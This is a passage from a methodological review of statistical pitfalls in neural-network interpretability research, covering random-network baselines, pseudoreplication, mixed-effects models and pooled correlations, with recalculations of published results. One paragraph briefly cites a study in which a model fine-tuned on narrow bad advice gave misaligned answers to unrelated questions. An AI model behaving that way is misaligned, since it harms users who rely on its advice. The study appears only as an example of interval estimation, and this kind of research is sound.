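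Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that a whole-brain regression is a valid single-step procedure that tests every voxel, and that the scatter plot only describes what the test found. They also objected that Vul's survey asked researchers about plotting, and that the answers could not show whether an analysis was circular. They accepted that the correlations were overstated, though by less than Vul feared. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, saw the familiar problem of multiple testing, made worse by poorly described methods. They also thought that the focus on correlations confused effect size with significance. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) treated the problem as a case of selection bias, which was neither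 new nor limited to brain scans.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed with Vul that the correlations were inflated but disagreed about why. In Yarkoni's simulations, the main cause was the combination of small samples and strict corrected thresholds, and the inflation could be even worse than Vul had estimated. Low power causes this inflation in any small study, and a corrected threshold makes it worse. Lieberman and colleagues were right that a corrected test can establish that a relation exists, but the correlation at the selected voxel or neuron is still a poor estimate of the relation's strength.

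### Probing networks with random weights

Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the salmon experiment on language models, using networks with random weights instead of a dead salmon. They first applied standard interpretability tools to a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model from Google, using 300 film reviews. The tools could still produce plausible explanations, even though the network had learned nothing. They then used random networks as the baseline for a statistical test, in which a researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised ones, and compares the results using the p-value formula given above for shuffled ratings.

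Their first probing task was sentiment. They ran 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a trained BERT, averaged each sentence's activations at each layer, and fitted linear probes to predict whether the review was positive. They measured accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But when they compared the trained model with 20 randomised copies, no layer was significantly better, although the later layers did somewhat better than those of the copies. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

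The result was more positive for probes that labelled each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers remained significantly better than the 20 randomised networks. Their advantage over the randomised networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

The third task was geography. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models hold a linear map of the world, from which a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude. Méloux and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using activations averaged over the tokens of each place name. This time they kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone had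 an R² of about 0.45, meaning it predicted about 45% of the variation in coordinates. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. (The paper's first version, from December 2025, gave 0.12 for the embeddings, which the November 2026 version corrects.) The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers add something to the map, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

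With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a layer reaches it only by outperforming all 20. If one random network does equally well, the p-value rises to 0.095. BERT has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction across them requires a p-value of 0.0042, which takes at least 239 randomised networks. Results at 0.048 could pass the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only if all twelve layers reached that value. The part-of-speech result for the middle layers therefore could not have passed either correction. The newer version of the paper uses 100 networks, which lowers the minimum to 0.0099. That is still too high for Bonferroni, but it would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if at least three layers reached it. Méloux and colleagues note that the test is valid for any number of randomised networks, B, and that B only sets its resolution, which is true for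 a single layer chosen in advance.

These p-values also don't account for uncertainty from the choice of sentences, because every network processed the same ones. A researcher making a claim about film reviews in general would have to resample the sentences as well.

### What each null model rules out

A null model is a version of the data or network with the claimed relation removed. Different null models remove different things, so the meaning of a significant result depends on which one is used.

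| Null model | What stays the same | Explanation ruled out by a better real result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trained network and its activations | Overfitting or a lucky search | Any information in the text, including single words |
| All weights random | Architecture and texts | Information that survives random computation | Anything training added, including to the embeddings |
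| Random layers, trained embeddings | Embeddings, architecture and texts | Information already in the embeddings | Anything the trained layers added, whether or not it is the named concept |

A comparison with shuffled labels would have made every layer of BERT look meaningful in the sentiment task, because the trained and random networks both carry information about the words in a review. A comparison with random weights is a stricter test of that claim, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it is still easy to pass. Training changes nearly everything in a network, so a trained model can outperform a random one without containing the concept a researcher has named. In the danger study, a trained network might score higher because it represents how rare an activity is rather than how dangerous it is.

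*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a similar fault in brain research. Many studies test a new idea against a null model that omits accepted facts, and then present those facts as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 papers in a decade. The remedy is to include the known facts in the benchmark. The danger researcher would therefore test whether activations predict the ratings better than word frequency and the embeddings combined.

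Another null model rotates the activations at random. This is a good test of claims about individual neurons, because it replaces them with arbitrary directions that carry the same information overall. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, since the probe's weights can be rotated to match. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues that compared neurons with random directions in much the same way. Annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron and found a common pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for sentences picked at random. The experiment gives no reason to think that the neurons were special, though it covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions.

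Some methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of three language models and repeated the search on untrained copies. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained ones 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 175 features reached the 0.75 cut-off in two of the untrained models, and 11 did in the third. The gap is large, but the control used only one random seed per model. With B = 1, the Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 0.5, so the evidence for a difference is the size of the gap.

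### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The search for interpretable features now relies heavily on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Because there are so many latents, a language model usually writes a description of each one, and an automatic score measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active.

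In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
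- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which a token gets a new random vector every time it appears

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model then had to judge, from a latent's description alone, whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

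The likely reason is that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one sentence. Suppose an input x is a mixture of sparse causes z, so that x = Dz plus noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise, which is a different mixture of the same causes, and an autoencoder can still separate them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

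The scores missed a real difference between the trained and randomised models, which Heap and colleagues found by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents became more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low, because many latents responded to just one or a few tokens. The study therefore shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation. It does not show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that.

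Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on activations from trained models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with one part of each autoencoder frozen at random values or barely allowed to change. These nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

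A noisy interpretability score can hide a difference between trained and random networks, so similar scores don't prove that the two are equally interpretable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline, such as the text corpus, the sample of examples and the model that writes the descriptions, together caused more variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. When only the corpus changed, the intraclass correlation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers comparing trained and random networks should therefore use the same pipeline for both and repeat the comparison on several corpora.

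### Testing a layer from the top down

Even with a good null model, a test of what each neuron contributes beyond the rest of its layer may miss two neurons that carry the same information, because neither adds anything once the other is known. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) tests groups of neurons first.

The method, CUTTIE, arranges the neurons of a layer in a tree. The whole layer is at the top, strongly correlated neurons share a branch, and single neurons are at the bottom. At each branch, it tests whether the branch's neurons carry information about the target that the rest of the layer doesn't. It predicts both the target and the branch's activations from the remaining neurons, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It moves down a branch only if the result there is significant, meaning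 a p-value of at most α|C|/M for a branch with |C| of the layer's M neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons with α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a branch of 16 and 0.0008 for a single neuron.

These thresholds keep the family-wise error rate at or below α. The largest branches that contain no extra information don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M and their thresholds to at most α. Smaller branches inside them add no risk, because the procedure reaches them only after making a mistake on the larger branch. To cover L layers, the researcher can divide α by L. The method avoids circularity by using separate data to train the network, build the tree and run the tests.

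In simulations with 32 neurons, the error rate stayed close to the intended 5%. The neurons with the strongest average activity included a wrong one almost every time. Testing each neuron without accounting for the others also failed when irrelevant neurons were correlated with relevant ones. When two neurons were nearly duplicates, CUTTIE usually found the pair even with the smallest samples, but it needed at least 2,000 inputs to identify the individual neurons reliably.

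CUTTIE was applied to a real network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in each of 12 cell types. Using 18,000 held-out stretches, it selected 112 of the 352 neurons in five layers, with a family-wise error rate of at most 2.5%. Many of them responded to DNA patterns that biologists already associate with the relevant cell types. The selection doesn't prove that those patterns cause the differences between cells, since the cause could be some other property of the DNA region that accompanies them. Nobody has yet applied the method to a language model, where a concept may lie along a direction that involves thousands of neurons. The paper proposes extending the tests from neurons to directions as one of the next steps.

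## Repeated measurements that are not independent

Correcting for a search starts from p-values, which are right only if the analysis uses the right number of independent observations. Pseudoreplication means counting related measurements, such as repeated weighings of the same mouse, as separate evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the ecologist Hurlbert with formalising the error.

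### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher has n responses with m tokens each, and every token has a score with variance σ². Two scores from the same response correlate at the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is also the share of the total variance that lies between responses. The average of one response adds up m scores and divides by m. Its variance therefore contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of σ² × ICC, all divided by m²:

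Var(response average) = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ICC]/m

Averaging over n independent responses divides this by n. Since N independent observations would give a variance of σ²/N, the effective sample size is

N = nm/(1 + (m − 1)ICC)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. For 50 responses of 200 tokens:

| ICC | Effective sample size | Ordinary standard error too small by a factor of |
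|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 478 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 14 |

At an ICC of 0.5, a test that treats all 10,000 observations as independent would give a significant result about 84% of the time even if the true average were zero. Longer responses would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of responses divided by the ICC, which is 100 here. Doubling the number of responses would double the effective sample size.

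Neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones, but the formula still works for an average with the mean correlation over all pairs of tokens in a response in place of the ICC. For a correlation between two unrelated quantities, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1) times the product of their ICCs. A label that is fixed for the whole response, such as whether the final answer is correct, has an ICC of 1, so the table applies unchanged. If the label varies from token to token with an ICC of 0.1, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 900 independent ones.

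Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three chatbots for advice on ten personal dilemmas and measured how much more individualist the advice was than survey answers from the user's country. The results can be used to check the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary t-test on 280 responses gave t = 10.80. With 28 responses per dilemma and an ICC of 0.27 for dilemmas, the design effect is 8.3, so t should fall to about 3.75. Models that allowed for clustering gave values from 3.86 to 6.81, depending on how they grouped the responses. An appendix to the paper describes the ordinary test as conservative because of its inflated degrees of freedom, but inflated degrees of freedom make a test less conservative. The finding still holds, although with only ten dilemmas a value of 3.86 means a p-value of about 0.004.

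### Probes that recognise the response

Token activations from the same response can be similar enough to identify that response. In one demonstration, a researcher recorded the layer 10 activations of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at every token of its answers to 50 exam questions, then trained a logistic regression to predict which response each token came from. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which assigns tokens to folds at random, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The researcher suspected an error because the accuracy was so high, but a random forest still reached 65%.

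Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from a single token whether the model's final answer will be correct. All tokens in a response have the same label, and ordinary cross-validation puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A classifier could then be right on more than 90% of test tokens by matching each token to its response and reusing that response's label from the training set, even if each response's label had been assigned at random.

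Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping each response whole:

1. Divide the 50 responses, not the tokens, into five sets of ten.
2. Fit the probe on the tokens of 40 responses.
3. Test it on the other ten, and repeat until every response has been in the test set once.

With coin-flip labels, accuracy now falls to about 50% on average. If several responses answer the same question, they should be grouped by question. Grouping corrects the accuracy estimate but doesn't change how the probe is fitted, so the probe may still fit quirks of the training responses, and extra tokens from those responses can make this worse. Using one token per response avoids that problem and is often good enough.

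### Twenty reasoning traces

Cross-validation deals with prediction. For a correlation between two continuous quantities, the simplest remedy is to calculate it separately in each independent unit. One study of reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, built two matrices per trace. Both described how much each sentence affected later ones, one using changes in the model's token probabilities and the other using the readable text. Each matrix held 1,000 to 40,000 values, so the 20 traces gave more than 100,000 pairs.

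The researchers correlated the two matrices within each trace and found a positive correlation in 18 of the 20. A sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if positive and negative correlations were equally likely:

p = 2 × (190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ = 0.0004

The three numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 positives. The 95% interval for the share of such traces with a positive correlation is 68% to 99%. With 11 positives and 9 negatives, the p-value would be 0.82.

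Pooling can hide that difference. If each trace contributed 10,000 pairs, an 11-to-9 split would look like 110,000 pairs in favour and 90,000 against, which is 45 standard deviations from an even split. Yet if just one of the 11 traces had gone the other way, the split would have been even. The values within a matrix are not independent either, because each sentence contributes to many of them. The sign test is still valid in that case because it only requires the traces to be independent, so two attempts at the same problem should not count as two traces.

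### Eight prompts and many emotion probes

The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a comparison with the same structure. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a reader would expect in the reply, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. They compared the emotion probes' scores at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant" just before the reply, and averaged over the model's 20-token reply. Scores in the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores at the colon and at 0.59 with scores at the user's punctuation. The team concludes that the colon carries "prepared" emotional content into the reply.

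This kind of correlation pools over both probes and prompts. Each point pairs one probe's score at the earlier token with its average score in the reply, for one prompt. Using all 171 emotion probes would give 1,368 points, and using the 12 emotions from one of the study's other tests would give 96, but there are only eight prompts in either case.

| Observations counted | Interval for colon and reply (r = 0.87) | Interval for user and reply (r = 0.59) |
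|---|---|---|
| 1,368 points | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| 8 prompts | 0.43 to 0.98 | −0.20 to 0.91 |

Neither row is quite right. Different probes add information about a single prompt, but "afraid" and "scared" add little to each other. The overlap in the second row doesn't settle the comparison, because both correlations come from the same eight replies. A better analysis would calculate both correlations across the probes for each prompt, then count the prompts on which the colon had the higher correlation. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.008 if that were true of all eight prompts and 0.07 if it were true of seven.

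The study also reports a correlation of 0.11 between the scores at the user's punctuation and those at the colon. If all three correlations came from the same points, the two earlier scores together would have to account for at least 98% of the variation in the reply scores, after allowing for rounding. That is implausibly high for averages over short replies, so the study probably computed the correlations from different selections or scalings of the scores.

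Even if the colon predicted the reply better on all eight prompts, there would be two other possible explanations. The colon is closer to the reply than the user's punctuation is, and nearby tokens have similar activations whatever they represent. Comparing other pairs of tokens at the same distances would show how much of the colon's advantage comes from position. The prompts were also chosen so that the user's emotion would be a poor guide to the reply, which favours the colon. The eight prompts can show that the colon often predicts the reply better when user and assistant differ in emotion, but not how large the advantage is in ordinary conversations.

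### Resampling and shuffling by group

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends averaging to one value per independent unit when variation within the unit is only a nuisance. A researcher with 20 replies to each of 30 prompts would calculate 30 averages, one per prompt, and run an ordinary test on them.

For statistics that are hard to average, a cluster bootstrap can account for the dependence between replies to the same prompt. The researcher resamples whole prompts and keeps every reply to each prompt she draws. Resampling individual replies would break up these groups and make the confidence interval too narrow.

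*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats the prompt as the unit of analysis throughout. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on narrow bad advice and had another model judge its answers to unrelated questions. Of 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, 27.7% were judged misaligned, with an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given a narrower interval, from 25.8% to 29.6%. The wider interval is about what 170 independent answers would give. Eight of the prompts had 50 answers in each of three runs and the others had four per run, so those eight supplied more than half of the answers.

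A restricted permutation test shuffles labels only in ways that preserve the groups. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used one to test whether retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy a needed fact from earlier in a text, have larger or smaller query weights than other heads. LLaMA-2 has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and 42 of those heads were retrieval heads. A t-test that treated every head as independent gave p = 0.000007. When Bayram shuffled the labels only within each layer, so that every layer kept its number of retrieval heads, the p-value rose to 0.43. Retrieval heads are more common in some layers than in others, and weights also differ by layer, which is enough to produce the first result. In OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, the difference remained significant under the restricted test (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.0003), but the two differences were in opposite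 directions.

For LLaMA-3.1 the restricted test gave p = 0.9998, which Bayram counts as no effect. A p-value this high means that nearly every shuffle produced a larger absolute difference than the real labels did, which would happen about once in 5,000 times if the labels were interchangeable within layers. The shuffled differences probably centre on the gap between layers instead of on zero. The real difference is extreme when measured from that centre, so retrieval heads in this model probably do differ from their neighbours. A two-sided restricted test should measure distance from the centre of the shuffled results.

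Shuffling labels within groups only works when the labels vary within a group. If every token of a response has the same label, the shuffle changes nothing, and the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole responses instead.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model keeps all the observations and models the grouping explicitly. For observation i in group j, the version with a random intercept is

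yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β₁ is the slope shared by all groups, uⱼ shifts every observation in group j by the same amount, and eᵢⱼ is the residual. Fitting the model estimates τ², the variance of u across groups, and σ², the variance of e. The ICC after adjusting for x is τ²/(τ² + σ²).

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a random intercept gives every pair of observations in a group the same covariance, τ². When the data fit this assumption, the model's standard errors agree with the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends for evaluations. The two can disagree when some groups are much more tightly correlated than others. In the paper's simulations, ignoring the groups made standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

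A random intercept lets groups differ in level but assumes that x has the same effect in all of them. A random slope adds a term vⱼxᵢⱼ, so that each group has its own slope, β₁ + vⱼ. A mixed model of the 20 reasoning traces that omits this term could repeat the mistake of pooling and estimate a single positive slope with false precision, even though 11 of the traces have positive slopes and 9 have negative ones. When the term is included, the variance of the average slope is at least the variance of the slopes divided by the number of groups, however many observations each group contains. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual performance, gives each of its seven models its own slope for how finely the tokenizer splits a language's words. Some of these slopes are positive and others negative, so a single pooled slope came out near zero.

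In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used a mixed model to relate activations to behaviour. Language models tend to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is plausible. They measured this content effect as the average of two accuracy gaps, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. For example, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 61% of those with implausible conclusions. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98% with implausible conclusions and 68% with plausible ones. The gaps are 39 and 31 points, so the content effect is 0.35.

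The team also extracted one direction for validity and another for plausibility from each model, and measured how closely they aligned by cosine similarity. They tested ten models with two styles of prompting, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and three wordings of each. This gave 60 model-prompt pairs. They dropped three because small models that had been told to reason step by step mostly answered directly. The regression on the remaining 57 was

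content effect ~ prompting style + similarity + (1 | model)

where the last term is a random intercept for each model. The slope for similarity was 0.557, with a standard error of 0.233, p = 0.017 and an interval from 0.10 to 1.01. An increase of 0.1 in similarity therefore went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. Prompting without step-by-step reasoning added 0.19.

The interval relies on a normal distribution, which is optimistic for ten models. Using a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, as a test on ten separate slopes would, widens the interval to between 0.03 and 1.08 and raises the p-value to 0.04. Bertolazzi and colleagues also take the small variance of the random intercept, 0.001, as a sign that the relationships were consistent across models. That variance shows only that the models had similar levels of content effect after accounting for the other terms.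 A random slope would measure how much the slope varied across models, but it would be hard to estimate from at most six points per model.

The ten models also belong to only three families, and the three Qwen-2.5 models had the largest content effects without step-by-step reasoning. If their validity and plausibility directions are also the most similar for some unrelated reason, much of the association could come from that one family. Adding the plausibility direction to activations changed the models' judgements of validity, which is separate causal evidence that the two concepts interact. The regression is suggestive evidence for the narrower claim that models with more alignment between the directions show more bias.

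### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a version of this problem in experiments on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs at random and test how people handle them. With enough people, both can find a significant difference between nouns and verbs, but in opposite directions. Both results are sound for the words used, but it is a mistake to treat those words as if there were no others and then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

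Judd and colleagues made the same case for social psychology in 2012, recommending models that treat both the people and the stimuli as random samples. In an activation study of one model, sampled replies correspond to the people and prompts to the stimuli. Sampling hundreds of replies to ten prompts makes the result precise for those ten prompts, but not necessarily for prompts in general.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, supply numbers for this. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 41%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and repeated sampling for 11%. Suppose the ten prompts were a random sample and the aim was to estimate one model's average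 originality over all such prompts. In units of 1% of the total variance, the variance of that estimate would be

(36.4 + 12.1)/10 + 10.6/1,000 = 4.9

With only one reply to each prompt, the standard error would be 5.9. Collecting 100 times as many replies to the same ten prompts therefore cuts it by only 9%, while going from ten prompts to twenty, with one reply each, cuts it by 29%.

Haase and colleagues warn against the fixed-effect fallacy, but they computed their own interval for the prompts' share of variance (35.8% to 37.1%) by resampling replies within each combination of model and prompt. The interval therefore applies only to the ten prompts they wrote, and a different ten could easily give a share far outside it.

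No test can determine whether a factor should count as fixed. *Can We Count on LLMs?* treats this as a judgement about which details matter to the claim. As a practical guide, prompts are a sample if someone repeating the study would be free to choose different ones.

### Few clusters, and the case for simple averages

All these methods need enough independent groups. Lin suggests at least about 20 for a multilevel model (another name for a mixed-effects model). With fewer than five tested models, Lin advises treating the results as essentially descriptive and not generalising to other models. *GYROval* puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Lin also cautions that no cut-off is safe for every design, because the ICC and the balance of group sizes also matter.

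About five groups is a natural limit because, even if all five agree in direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.06, which is still above 0.05. A t-test on group averages can reach 0.05, but with three groups its 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, and three averages are too few to check the assumption of normality. The cluster bootstrap does not solve this, because it only resamples the same few groups. A researcher with three models and 200 independent prompts can still generalise to other prompts for those three models.

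Even when there are enough groups for a multilevel model, some researchers prefer simple averages, partly because many people in interpretability are unfamiliar with multilevel models and can't tell whether a paper has specified one correctly. An average correlation across 20 traces, with a count of how many were positive, is easy to check. Lin points out that with groups of equal size, averaging is mathematically equivalent to multilevel modelling. Averaging the traces' correlations also allows the relation to differ from trace to trace, which a multilevel model does only if the researcher includes a random slope.

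Mandujano Reyes gives two examples of how these statistical models can go wrong unnoticed. An initial comparison of six language models on 1,497 questions grouped the questions by subject but left out a term for the individual question. The omission raised the standard error of a difference between language models from 0.0130 to 0.0157. In an early version of a simulation, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the data were clustered, so the statistical model ignored the clustering.

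Averaging works less well when groups differ greatly in size, because a trace with 1,000 values then counts as much as one with 40,000. It also can't handle two overlapping groupings. If 12 models answer the same ten prompts, the 12 per-model averages all depend on the quirks of those prompts, and the ten per-prompt averages all depend on the quirks of those models. A conclusion about both new models and new prompts needs a mixed-effects model with random effects for each.

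## Pooling data from different scenarios

Resampling whole groups gives a pooled correlation an interval of the right width, but the correlation still mixes the relation between scenarios with the relation within each one. Suppose the danger researcher takes several scenarios, such as cave diving and frying fish, and writes ten versions of each with varying amounts of danger. Scores and ratings could correlate because the cave-diving prompts have higher scores and higher ratings than the fish-frying prompts, but any of the many differences between a cave and a kitchen could produce that pattern. They could also correlate because, among the ten cave-diving prompts, the more dangerous ones have higher scores, which is much better evidence that the direction tracks degrees of danger.

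### The two parts of a pooled correlation

Every score equals its scenario's average plus a deviation from that average, and the same is true of every rating. Within a scenario, the deviations add up to zero. When the researcher multiplies out the covariance (the numerator of r, divided by the number of items), the terms that pair an average with a deviation therefore cancel. What remains is the covariance of the scenario averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the two total standard deviations gives

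r_total = η_x η_y r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) r_within

Here η_x² is the share of the variance in scores that lies between scenarios, and η_y² is the same share for ratings. The term r_between is the correlation between the scenarios' average scores and average ratings, and r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each scenario's averages from its items' scores and ratings. η² resembles the intraclass correlation but includes the noise in the averages, so with eight scenarios of eight items each, it averages 0.11 even if the scenarios don't differ.

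| Between-scenario share (both quantities) | r_between | r_within | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |

In the top row, the pooled correlation is 0.72 even though scores and ratings are unrelated within each scenario. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this Yule's association paradox. In the better-known Simpson's paradox, a relation changes direction when the data are split into groups, as happens when r_between is −0.9 and r_within is 0.5.

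*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) encountered Simpson's paradox when pooling data from three language models. It compared a measure of how similar two African languages are in a model's embeddings with how well the ability to recognise names transferred from one language to the other. The Spearman correlation was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of model and language pair, but 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 within the individual models. AfriBERTa had the highest average similarity but the worst average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the positive correlation within each one.

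Pooling can also hide a relation. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) looked for statistics of a model's activations that predict how much the model gains from a change in how it answers questions in several African languages. One statistic, angular dispersion, had 76% of its variance between languages, and its correlation with the outcome fell from 0.296 to 0.061 after controlling for language. Another, effective rank, had only 4% of its variance between languages, and its correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127 with the same control. Differences between languages could contribute as much as the square root of that 4% share, or 0.2, to the pooled correlation, which is enough to cancel a weak relation within languages. An analyst who screened features by pooled correlation would have kept angular dispersion and dropped effective rank, although the correlations within languages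 favour the opposite choice.

Social scientists have known about this since 1950, when *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson) compared individual and state correlations in the American census. Across individuals, the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118. Across states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were native-born and the percentage who could read was −0.526. Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be literate, but they tended to live in states where literacy was high. A correlation between group averages is called an ecological correlation, and treating it as a correlation across individuals is the ecological fallacy. In the formula, the ecological correlation is r_between, which can have any value regardless of r_within.

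### Sixty-four activities in eight categories

The emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a prominent correlation pooled across eight categories of activity. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in these categories: Helpful, Engaging, Social, Self-curiosity, Neutral, Aversive, Misaligned and Unsafe. They had the model choose an activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, then used the choices to compute an Elo score (a rating system from chess) for each activity. They also ran the emotion probes on the text of each activity. Across the 64 activities, Elo correlated with the "blissful" probe at 0.71 and with the "hostile" probe at −0.74.

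The thousands of comparisons make each Elo score more precise, but they add no activities or categories. Differences between the categories alone could produce both correlations. The Unsafe activities, which include planning a terrorist attack, have an average Elo of 599, and the Helpful ones, which include writing poetry, average 2,002. A probe that only separated violent text from harmless text would correlate strongly with Elo, even if it were unrelated to which of two harmless tasks the model prefers.

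The two headline correlations can't settle this, but a within-category analysis can go further. It subtracts each category's average from the Elo scores and from the probe values, then correlates what is left. The paper's appendix lists the category, Elo score and both probe values of every activity, and a calculation from that list gives:

| Correlation with Elo | Blissful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
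| All 64 activities | 0.72 | −0.74 |
| Averages of the eight categories | 0.96 | −0.91 |
| Within categories | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Within categories, leaving out Social | 0.10 | −0.25 |

Differences between categories account for 65% of the variance in Elo, 55% of the variance in the blissful probe and 64% in the hostile probe. They contribute 0.58 of the pooled correlation of 0.72, and the relation within categories contributes the other 0.14. The paper reports a pooled correlation of 0.71, and the difference is probably due to the rounded probe values in the list.

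A weaker relation remains within categories, but most of it comes from one category, Social. This category contains four pleasant activities, such as being thanked for help, and four unpleasant ones, such as having one's competence doubted, so it is really two categories under one name. It supplies 80% of the within-category covariance between Elo and the blissful probe. With Social included, the within-category correlations have intervals of 0.10 to 0.56 for the blissful probe and −0.63 to −0.20 for the hostile probe. Without it, the intervals are −0.18 to 0.37 and −0.49 to 0.03, and both include zero. In individual categories, the blissful correlation ranges from −0.44 in Neutral to 0.94 in Social, and is positive in four categories and negative in four. The hostile correlation is negative in five and positive in three.

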